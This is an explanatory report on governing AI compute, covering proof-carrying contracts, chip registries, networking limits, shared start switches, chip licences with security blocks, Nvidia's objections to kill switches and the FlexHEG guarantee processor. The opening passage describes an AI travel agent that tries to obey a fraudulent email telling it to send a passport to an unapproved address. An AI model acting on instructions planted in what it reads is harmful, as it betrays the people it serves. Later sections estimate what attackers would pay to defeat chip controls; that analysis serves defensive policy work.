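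A newer approach leaves the neural network alone and requires proofs about what it does. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, confine an AI agent to a software enclosure called the Airlock. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, and each use must come with a proof that it respects an agreed contract. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, whose contract caps spending at €2,000 and allows it to send a passport only to the designated consulate. A fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to comply but cannot prove that the address is approved, so the Airlock blocks the message without having to recognise the email as fraudulent.

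This avoids having to prove things about neural networks, and the researchers have checked their general guarantees in Lean. But it is still difficult to state what people want, and Ciliberto and colleagues say that enforcement cannot repair a contract that specifies the wrong thing. When a condition cannot be written as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties choose an AI model in advance and treat its verdict as true. The guarantees also require the software and the descriptions of the tools to be accurate. Finally, the Airlock binds only an agent whose operator has agreed to use it, whereas Russell wants a check that works even when the operator does not want one.

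## The 2024 proposal for a chip registry, networking limits and shared control

Russell's chip would have to establish that a program is safe, which nobody can yet do for a leading AI model. It is easier to check who owns a chip, how many other chips it works with, and whether the right people have approved a job. In their February 2024 paper on regulating compute, Sastry and colleagues describe a measure based on each: a registry of chips, a limit on the connections between them, and a start switch that several parties control together.

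### What the nineteen authors agreed to

Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Another was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. According to a note on the first page, being an author does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by the author's employer, so the paper is not OpenAI's plan. It is not Bengio's plan either. The names are listed roughly in order of contribution, and Bengio is eighteenth and not one of the eight primary authors.

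The authors also write that their views on which measures would be desirable, if any, "vary significantly", and they call many of the measures "sketches". Bengio's name on the paper shows that he thought a chip registry was worth discussing, but it does not show that he wants one.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The paper lists twelve measures, four for each of three purposes. The first purpose is visibility, or knowing who is developing what. Governments could collect public information about data centres, require reports from cloud companies, register chips, or monitor what chips do without reading anyone's files. An outside observer can often tell a cluster that serves customers from one that trains a model, because the first has constant internet traffic while the second mostly reads data stored nearby.

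Allocation means influencing who gets compute. A government could give cheap computing time to medical researchers or poorer countries, or several governments could build a joint research centre. The boldest idea is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them gradually. In one illustration, officials who think AI is advancing too quickly fill only half of each order and keep the rest for at least six months, so a company that orders 10,000 chips gets 5,000. The factories would still sell everything they made, but the stored chips would lose value, and officials would control the pace of a whole field, a power society rarely gives anyone. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether a reserve would be wise.

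Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. A cloud company might demand a safety audit before renting out a large cluster, and this would need no new technology. The other enforcement measures rely on changes to the chips, and Sastry and colleagues call these "highly speculative".

### Following one chip through a registry

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had already proposed monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. In the 2024 version, everyone who makes, sells or resells an AI chip would report each transfer to an international registry, and auditors would check the entries. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove or copy. A chip's life might then look like this:

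| Event | Who reports it | New entry for chip A-417 |
|---|---|---|
| The factory finishes the chip | Manufacturer | Belongs to the designer, in Taiwan |
| A cloud company buys it | Designer | Belongs to the cloud company, at an address in Malaysia |
| The cloud company sells it second-hand | Cloud company | Belongs to a university in Brazil |
| The university scraps it | University | Destroyed |

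*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) includes draft text for a similar rule in the United States. The old owner would have until the end of the following month to report a transfer, so a sale on 10 May would have to be reported by 30 June. The report would give the chip's serial number, the new owner, the operator of the new location and whether anyone had declared the chip lost. The draft has no entry for scrapped chips. A full registry would need one, because otherwise smuggled chips could be passed off as scrapped.

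Suppose the cloud company bought 1,000 chips and has reported selling 250 and scrapping 50. It should have 700. If inspectors count 600, 100 chips have left without a report. The inspectors don't know where those chips went, but they know which serial numbers are missing and who must account for them. The registry also helps when a chip turns up in the wrong place. If A-417 is found in Shanghai but is registered in Malaysia, investigators can start with the last registered owner.

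However, a registry does not show that a chip has been smuggled until somebody counts the chips. Customs officers can detect uranium by its radiation, but they cannot detect a chip in a crate this way. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist reported that the American export control agency had six officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. Extrapolating from known cases, they estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Six people could not visit many data centres, so a registry would need either far more inspectors or chips that report their own location.

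Grunewald and Fist's draft also has gaps that smugglers could use. It covers only owners who move more than 100 items in three months, so 50 shell companies could each move 400 a year, 20,000 in total, without reporting any. It excludes leases as well, so it would not reveal remote use by Chinese companies.

Sastry and colleagues consider "ghost chips", which a factory makes without registering them. They think it would be very hard to build a secret factory that makes chips anywhere near the leading edge. An existing factory could under-report its output, but auditors could compare its reported output with the materials it bought. The chips already in use are probably a bigger problem. Their owners would have to register them years after the sale, and anyone who planned to hide some would leave them out. Chinese manufacturers would also stay outside the registry unless China joined.

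The research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the United States could easily require chips to be registered when they are made, because two or three American companies sold nearly all high-end AI chips. Making two foreign companies report a sale between them would be much harder. The US government would have to greatly extend its export law and threaten to cut off firms that refused, and its allies would probably object.

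Haydn Belfield, one of the 2024 paper's primary authors, defended the idea of a chip registry by saying that "Governments already track many economic transactions", as the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* reported when the paper came out. American businesses, for instance, must report cash payments above $10,000. The comparison is fair for a registry of data-centre chips, which few private individuals own, but it would be much weaker if the registry included the graphics cards in home computers.

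### Why large training runs need fast links

A registry counts chips without restricting them. Another measure in the paper would let people own any number of chips but make it impractical to combine them into one large machine.

The results that chips swap after each training step are corrections to the model's numbers. Without the swap, each chip would end up training a different model. If the model has 100 billion numbers and each correction takes two bytes, one step produces 200 gigabytes of corrections. Modern data centres commonly have links of 400 gigabits a second, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which is 50 gigabytes a second. Assume that the calculations for each step take 10 seconds:

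- at 50 gigabytes a second, sending takes 4 seconds and the whole step 14
- at 1 gigabyte a second, sending takes 200 seconds and the whole step 210

With the slow link, a three-month training run would take almost four years. Real clusters use many links at once and send results while they calculate, so the delays are shorter. Engineers still spend heavily on fast connections to avoid them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one version of the networking limit to a request for comment from the US Commerce Department. Each chip would have a list of approved chips, called a pod. It could exchange data at full speed with chips in its pod, but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with all others. A pod of 256 H100s could do useful work for a hospital or university, but would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations.

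The limit would apply to any program, so the chip would not have to detect what the program does, and nobody would have to report anything. But it would slow down legitimate work that needs many connected chips, possibly including climate models. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would stop the largest training runs without slowing such work. The limit would also do little to restrict inference. Once a developer has trained a model, separate pods can each run a copy without exchanging data, so a company could still operate millions of copies of a dangerous model.

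### Training across distant sites

Sastry and colleagues warned that training methods which need less communication could undermine their proposals, and those methods have improved quickly since. In these methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. If the pods in the example above combined results every 100 steps, they would calculate for 1,000 seconds and then send data for 200, so sending would take a sixth of their time instead of most of it. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work, but far less than the networking limit is meant to waste.

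The 2024 paper called it technically infeasible to train a model on many scattered gaming chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, and Rahman describes Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained with similar methods in 2026. These models are still small next to the leading ones. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated larger training runs spread over many small sites. He found that runs well above several of the thresholds in current laws are feasible, but that they waste more computing and become much more expensive as they grow. The method is therefore better suited to secretly reproducing last year's model than to building the best model in the world.

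*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between one organisation that links several data centres and many independent owners who pool their chips. A regulator can order the organisation to stop, but no one can switch off a whole training run shared among independent owners, and if some of them leave, the others may be able to carry on.

These methods weaken networking limits most, because they remove the need for fast links. They make a registry more useful, since it counts chips whether or not they are connected. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts for unexplained purchases and protecting whistle-blowers. He would also require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, even if the chips are slow. While large training runs still depend on specialised chips from a few manufacturers, sceptics go too far when they call governing AI compute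 hopeless. Ansari cites the argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This argument would become more persuasive if ordinary computers could handle large training runs.

### How several parties could share a start switch

The paper's third hardware idea is to require several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips will start it. Suppose the developer, its national regulator, a second government, an independent auditor and an international body each hold a secret key. The chips store the five matching public keys and a rule that a large run needs three signatures.

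1. The developer describes the run, including the size of the model, the data and the maximum number of operations.
2. Each party examines the description and signs it if it approves.
3. The chips check the signatures. They start if at least three are valid.
4. If the developer changes the description, the old signatures no longer fit and the developer has to ask again.

It takes three of the five parties to stop the run, because if only one or two refuse, the others can still supply the three signatures it needs. In general, if a run needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block it.

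| Signatures required | Refusals that block a run | Stolen keys that would start one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Sastry and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which every party must sign, so each has a veto. This arrangement is the hardest to abuse, but it is also the easiest to obstruct, because a party that loses its key or doesn't respond blocks every run. A rule requiring three of five signatures still works after two parties lose their keys, but it allows three parties to overrule the other two.

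Some nuclear weapons have a comparable lock, which opens only when more than one authorised person takes part. The people who unlock a weapon know what it does, but those who approve a training run would have to predict what the model will be able to do, and would need access to commercial secrets to do so. The paper suggests that a developer might use cryptography to prove particular facts about a run without revealing anything else.

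The signatories approve a description of the program, so the chips must still check that the program itself matches. A dishonest developer could describe a weather model and train something else, or split a run into parts small enough to need no approval. Ansari calls shared control speculative and reports that no prototype exists. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how they would protect their keys, or what should happen when one fails to reply.

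Shared control would stop a single company or government from starting a dangerous run on its own. But anyone with a veto could also use it against a competitor, or demand something unrelated in return for a signature. Sastry and colleagues point out that veto holders in other fields have blocked progress towards the goals their vetoes were meant to serve.

### Risks and five principles

The paper acknowledges that its measures could go wrong. Records of what people compute can expose their private lives or a company's plans. A regulator that collected such records from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies, and an employee who moved to a competitor could take the knowledge along. Officials could use control over compute to suppress dissent, and large companies could lobby for rules that keep out smaller ones. Countries that lose access to chips also have more reason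 to build their own supply chain, which no registry would cover.

The measures would also miss some dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Another group of researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one chip and $200. A registry would have listed that chip correctly, the job needed no fast links, and no sensible rule would have required five parties to approve it. As algorithms improve, the measures will miss more models, so Sastry and colleagues see compute policy partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

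They propose five principles to limit the harm:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI.
2. Use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that tells the regulator only whether a run complied.
3. Restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm is too great for penalties or compensation afterwards to be enough.
4. Review the lists of chips and the thresholds at least once a year.
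5. Write limits on the regulator's powers into law, and let people challenge its decisions in court.

Distributed training has made the first principle harder to keep, because a developer can avoid the rules by splitting the work among many small, exempt clusters. A regulator can lower the threshold, but each reduction subjects more universities and small companies to the rules when they have done nothing suspicious. A registry eases this conflict because it lets the regulator track large chip purchases without monitoring what every small owner does with their chips.

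### What governments have adopted and dropped

Governments have mostly adopted the measures that need only paperwork. The 2023 US executive order was already in force when the paper appeared. It required reports on large training runs and on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Networking speed therefore helped determine who had to report, but the order did not limit it. Those duties ended when Trump revoked the order. California and the European Union now impose safety and reporting duties on developers of large models. Ansari notes that the EU, like the United States under the old order, relies on developers' own figures for the compute they used and has no independent technical way to verify them.

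The US government also tried to allocate compute worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the administration formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access for Chinese companies.

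No government appears to have created a full chip registry, although Ansari thinks one would need only ordinary engineering. The November 2026 rule gives US officials some of the information a registry would provide. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Sales to buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but suppliers must report them. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Chip Security Act would add checks that chips stay in authorised places.

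Exporters selling H200 chips to China must also submit lists of remote users in countries of concern and plans for checking customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that the US government has almost no leverage once the chips arrive, because it then depends on Chinese companies to enforce the conditions. Networking limits built into the chip, or a start switch that requires foreign signatures, would in theory keep working after delivery. No government appears to have required either, and Ansari classifies both as speculative.

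## Chips that need a licence to keep working

A chip licence is a small signed file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it stops or slows down until a new licence arrives. The owner would therefore need approval repeatedly for as long as they want to use the chip, whereas the start switch in the 2024 paper would require it once, before a large training run. A chip licence is different from an export licence, which is a government's permission for a sale.

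Two American research organisations published the idea in January 2024, ten days apart. The Center for a New American Security set out a general framework in *Secure, Governable Chips*. In RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues examined how built-in limits might exempt some chips from export controls. They also studied how attackers might defeat such limits, according to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The researcher James Petrie has since worked out two detailed designs, one that needs only new firmware and another that builds the licence check into the chip's circuits.

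Licences would give a seller or a government some control over chips after delivery. Nvidia could refuse Megaspeed's next order, but it could do nothing about the chips it had already shipped. If those chips had needed licences, Nvidia or a government could have stopped renewing the licences.

### Licences, meters and throttles

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe the three parts of RAND's design in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle cuts the chip's performance when the allowance runs out. The throttle could, for example, slow only the transfer of data to and from memory.

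Clock cycles, the regular ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step, are probably the easiest thing to count. Petrie (2024) chose them in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* because every AI chip can already count them and they closely track how long the chip has run. The paper's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 roughly a week at a typical speed of about 1.7 billion cycles a second. A developer with 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so each chip would need a new licence about 42 times before the run ended, giving the issuer as many chances to stop it.

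### One licence from request to expiry

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each chip. Each block controls something the chip cannot work without, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right, and each needs its own licence. One block would go through this cycle:

1. The chip powers on. The block's allowance is zero, so the part it controls does not work.
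2. The block generates a random number 128 bits long. The chip's owner sends the number to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs the number together with an allowance, perhaps enough for a day, and sends both back.
4. The block checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. It also checks that the licence answers the number it has just made.
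5. If both checks succeed, the block adds the allowance to its counter. Each operation takes one off.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, and the chip's calculations go wrong or stop.

Petrie compares this to a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go. Nobody has to send the chip an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting or shielding the machine. The chip doesn't need an internet connection either, because the owner can carry the numbers and licences in and out on a storage device.

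The length of a licence determines how quickly the issuer can stop a chip. With daily licences, a chip that loses its permission runs for at most another day, but if the issuer's computers failed for two days, every honest customer's chips would stop too. Monthly licences avoid that problem but allow a dangerous training run to continue for weeks. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

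Ordinary servers could sign the licences fast enough. If 10,000 chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block needed two licences a day, the issuer would have to produce 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second. Owners of isolated data centres may object more to the data each chip would send out, about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers at a time. Petrie concedes that they may worry about other data being hidden in these numbers.

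### The chance of a repeated number

The random number prevents an owner from using one licence twice. If a block ever produced a number that the issuer had already signed, the owner could submit the old licence again. There are 2^128, or about 3.4×10^38, possible numbers, and Petrie assumes that the issuer has already signed 36×10^12 of them:

- 36×10^12 ÷ (3.4×10^38) ≈ 10^-25

The division is right, and the result is the chance that one new number matches an old one. However, the paper's count of earlier licences is ten times too high, which makes the design look slightly worse than it is. The paper assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, and five years of use. Those assumptions give 3.65×10^12 licences and a chance of about 10^-26. Even with the paper's higher count, the chance that any two of all those numbers match is only about two in a trillion.

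This assumes that the numbers are random. If a fault left only 40 of the 128 bits unpredictable, there would be about 1.1×10^12 possible numbers, fewer than the issuer had already signed, and an old licence would often match a new number. Petrie would therefore combine several sources of randomness in a block. Some blocks could instead use a permanent counter that never returns to an earlier value.

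### Firmware or thousands of circuits

Petrie's firmware version could be installed on chips already in use, which is a great advantage. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features, and in April 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop. Owners would have little reason to install it, so Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips, but a smuggler would ignore all of these.

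Firmware also relies on a few protections that are the same in every chip. A mistake in one signed release could unlock every chip that still accepts that release, and attackers can copy a software trick with almost no effort. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some gaming chips and within weeks released a test driver that accidentally lifted the restriction. Petrie thinks licensing would be simpler than the mining limit because the chip would not have to recognise what program it was running.

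With security blocks, an attacker would have to defeat nearly every block in a chip without damaging the circuits that the blocks control. The transistors that check the licence sit right next to the ones that do the work, so a clumsy change breaks both. Suppose that the attacker must defeat every block, that each attempt is independent, and that one failure ruins the chip. The chance of unlocking a chip would then be:

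| Chance of defeating one block | Chip with 1,000 blocks | Chip with 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The table's weak point is its assumption that the blocks fail independently. If they all use the same signature method, anyone who breaks it can defeat every block. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip, some with methods meant to resist quantum computers and some with no cryptography at all. A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows, and a valid licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper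 would know at most half of the 10,000 bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in each request. That would take roughly 2^25 guesses, or about a year if the block allows one guess a second.

The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Buying 10,000 chips would take about $300 million, which leaves $70,000 per chip for breaking the blocks. The design succeeds against such a project if unlocking a chip costs more than that. It offers much less protection against someone who needs only a few chips, perhaps to run a stolen model, because that person can spend far more on each one and ruin several along the way.

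A government that has the chips in its own laboratory and does not mind being caught is harder to defend against. CNAS distinguishes such "openly adversarial" settings from those in which attackers want to stay hidden or will spend little. Firmware and occasional inspections might be enough for a large cloud company that fears for its reputation, but not for a hostile state.

### What exists so far

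Petrie's two papers describe designs but report no simulation or prototype. Other engineers have built the main parts, including compact circuits for checking signatures and for generating random numbers, but no one appears to have built a chip with thousands of working security blocks. No manufacturer appears to sell an AI chip that needs an outside issuer's permission to keep computing.

The closest commercial product is probably Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain features of a chip. It shows that a digital licence can control a chip's features, but it has to stop customers from avoiding a fee, not withstand an army or a smuggling ring. CNAS notes that commercial security features generally do not protect against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

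CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to add adequate protection. It proposed starting with firmware licences on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, then adding seals that show tampering, and eventually making chips that resist tampering. New chips would then take years to replace the old ones.

Chip companies would also need a reason to do the work. CNAS suggested that the US government offer them access to export markets, for instance by not extending controls to new countries if the chips sold there had the agreed features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes tightening controls only on chips that lack those features. Either offer might appeal to a company that has lost much of its business in China, if foreign customers were still willing to buy a chip that the US government could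 help to switch off.

### What a licence can control

A licence controls whether a chip works, but it limits how people use the chip only if the issuer sets conditions for renewal and can check that they are met.

| Condition for renewal | What the issuer has to find out |
|---|---|
| The owner is an approved company | Who has the chip now |
| The chip stays in Malaysia | Where the chip is |
| Nobody uses it in a training run above 10^26 operations | How many chips work together, and on what |
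| The police do not use it to pick out Uyghur faces | What the customer's software does and who sees the results |

The licence issuer cannot answer any of these questions from the random number in a request. If a chip registered in Malaysia is in Shanghai, its registered owner can forward the chip's request to the issuer and send back the licence, which works in either place. A later paper, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), therefore recommends basing licensing decisions on some form of verification, such as checking the chip's location.

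The meters could give some clues about how the chips are being used. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that they are working together on one job, possibly a large training run, and much lighter traffic suggests separate tasks. But a hospital using chips to detect tumours and a police force using them to recognise faces may produce almost the same readings. Enforcing a rule about the program itself would need extra hardware, such as the sealed second processor in the FlexHEG design.

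Licences would still have helped in the Urumqi case. Once the press had described the surveillance centre, the issuer could have asked Sugon for an explanation and refused to renew the licence. Microsoft had much the same power over Unit 8200, but refusing to renew a licence would also have stopped any harmless work on the same chips.

Renting out chips achieves much of this without a new circuit. In an article for CNAS (2025), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the RAND paper, argued that the United States should rent computing power to China through the cloud instead of selling it chips, because a provider can cut off access at any stage. A licensed chip adds little if the customer accepts renting, so licensing matters mainly for chips that are sold.

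### Nvidia's case against kill switches

NVIDIA says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company post from August 2025, that its chips do not and should not have such features. David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

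Reber's main argument is that a kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to use. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies hurried to repair them, and he thinks it would be perverse to add a weakness on purpose. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could kill someone.

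He also objects that a kill switch takes control away from the chip's owner. Reber compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that the customer should not be driving. Others compare it to the feature that erases a stolen phone, but the phone's owner chooses to use that feature. Nvidia prefers software that monitors and repairs its chips with the customer's knowledge and consent.

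Some of this does not apply to the licensing proposals. CNAS wants licences mainly for data-centre chips, which would leave out cars and most medical scanners. The licences would not be secret, because owners would have to request one every day or week. Petrie's blocks do not accept shutdown commands, so a hacker who broke into the connection could withhold licences but could not stop a chip that still had an allowance.

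Eight months before Reber's post, CNAS had similarly written that a licence "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and said it did not advocate one. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because an issuer can stop a chip within a day by refusing to renew its daily licence, and most owners would call that a kill switch. The parking-brake comparison therefore still works with a small change, in which the dealer cannot stop the car on the motorway but the customer must ask him for a new key every morning.

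The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Having thousands of blocks protects the chip from one broken circuit, but they all depend on the same issuer or group of issuers. Petrie also acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The manufacturer couldn't fix such a flaw over the internet, as it can with faulty firmware, because the blocks are part of the chip's circuitry.

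### China's questions about the H20

China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, a few days before the post appeared, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell this weakened chip to China again about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia could already track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia replied that nothing in its chips would give anyone remote access or control.

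Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said Nvidia must provide convincing proof that its chips were secure.

The regulator's published statement gave no technical evidence of an off-switch, and a proposal to build one is not evidence that it exists. China also had a commercial motive, because doubts about the H20 help Chinese chipmakers. But there were some grounds for suspicion. China Daily (2025) reported that the statement came after US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. American research organisations had also been publishing plans for chips that stop working without permission.

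The episode supports Nvidia's argument that off-switches would drive customers away. Beijing questioned the company over a mere rumour, and a real licensing system would confirm that rumour. Supporters of licensing can answer that buyers could inspect a published design, whereas nobody can easily prove that a chip has no hidden features. Publishing the design might reassure a customer in Brazil who fears a secret switch, but not a Chinese company that fears the American government will openly refuse to renew its licences.

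### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and officials with legal authority could combine the parts to listen in. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed the chip, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

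In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the Clipper chip's encryption while preventing the government from listening. This is a warning for supporters of chip licences, though a different one from Nvidia's. The chip's own users could have defeated the control, and a licence is also meant to restrain a chip's users.

The comparison is unfair in other ways. The Clipper chip let the government read private conversations. A stolen licence key would let a thief run chips without permission, but it would not reveal what anyone had computed. CNAS named the Clipper chip as an example to avoid, and prefers the Secure Enclave, a part of Apple's phones and laptops that allows only legitimate system software to run. That comparison is too favourable to licences, because a chip licence restricts the owner for other people's protection, whereas the Secure Enclave mostly protects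 owners from thieves.

### Stolen keys and coercive issuers

Anyone who stole the issuer's secret key could sign unlimited licences, and the licences would no longer restrict the chips. If the issuer lost the key and had no copy, every chip that relied on it would eventually stop working for good. Petrie proposes backups in several countries, specialised devices that use the key without revealing it, and different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

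The issuer could also abuse its position. A government in a trade dispute could threaten to let another country's licences lapse, and that country's banks and hospitals might have a week to find other computers. O'Gara and colleagues warn about giving regulators too much power to restrict how people use chips. CNAS mentions the manufacturer as a possible issuer, but Petrie advises against it, partly because fear of bad publicity may keep a company from refusing a customer. Nvidia would face that pressure if it had to carry out Huang's promise to cut off a developer of unsafe AI.

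Supporters would divide the power to grant licences among several issuers and require signatures from perhaps two-thirds of them for each licence. As with the shared start switch, requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also makes it easier for a few issuers to block a licence. Issuers could reduce the danger of coercion by granting year-long licences, but they would then have to wait up to a year to stop a dangerous project.

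CNAS sees an advantage in letting governments require the mechanism now and leave it unused until a threat appears. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise describes licences as a pause button for regulators or a treaty body. A buyer in another country has to consider who might control the licences several years after the sale, and under what law. A public licensing law, with fixed grounds for refusal and a court that could overrule the issuer, would address part of that concern, but the technical designs do not specify those rules.

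## FlexHEG, a sealed processor that enforces agreed rules

A licence controls whether a chip may run, but its issuer learns almost nothing about what the chip is running. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would add a small second processor to each AI chip and seal the two in one case. The second processor could see the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip. It could check the chip's work against a set of rules, give the owner a signed report to show others, and stop the chip if it breaks a rule. FlexHEG is meant mainly for rival states that might want to limit AI together but would not let each other's inspectors read their training code.

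### Bengio's route to hardware

Yoshua Bengio asked for controls on computing power about a year before the first FlexHEG papers came out. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Bengio (2023) suggested that governments monitor and possibly restrict large computing capabilities, and register any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. He also wanted a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but he did not propose any change to the chips.

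In a stricter statement to a Senate forum that December, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that developers should have to show that a potentially dangerous system is safe before they fully train or release it, and that a regulator should have a "secure one-way off-switch" in case it isn't. He pointed out that governments know where uranium is, and wrote that they must also know the location of the most advanced models and the hardware to train them. The off-switch was for AI systems, and he did not say whether it should be in the chips.

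Bengio turned to the chips themselves in October 2024, in an essay for the Aspen Institute, an American policy forum. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) argued that a treaty on advanced AI would work only if countries could check on each other, and that no reliable way to check existed. He thought hardware mechanisms might provide one, ideally mechanisms flexible enough to adapt as rules and technology change, and cited an interim report on FlexHEG alongside the RAND and CNAS papers on chip licences. This amounts to support for research into the approach rather than for a particular design.

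### Who designed it and who paid

Bengio's website hosts that interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, but he is not one of its authors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) dated it 23 August 2024. The colleagues were Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The website also hosts a short memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which names no author, so there is no basis for quoting it as Bengio's own words. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* credits Dalrymple with the original concept. It is the first part of a three-part report that ARIA commissioned and the same four researchers developed from the interim version in 2025.

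Private donors provided most of the money for prototypes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants: $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risks; and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. Two companies, Earendil and Amodo Design, were to receive well over half of the total. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, was to receive $29,000.

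### The guarantee processor and the interlock

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, proposes that the second processor, called the guarantee processor, be small, simple and open source. An AI chip is too complicated for a foreign government to audit, and its maker would not reveal the design. A small processor with a published design is much easier to check, and each country's experts could take apart randomly chosen samples to see whether they match the design. A cautious group of states could also install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority result, so that one corrupt supplier could not decide the outcome.

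The guarantee processor can't repeat everything the AI chip does, but it can check samples. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 similar computing units, and Petrie and Aarne think it would be useful if the guarantee processor could redo the work of one of them. If it recalculated one result in 192, chosen at random, a developer who falsified a single result would probably go undetected, but the probability of falsifying 1,000 results undetected would be (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%.

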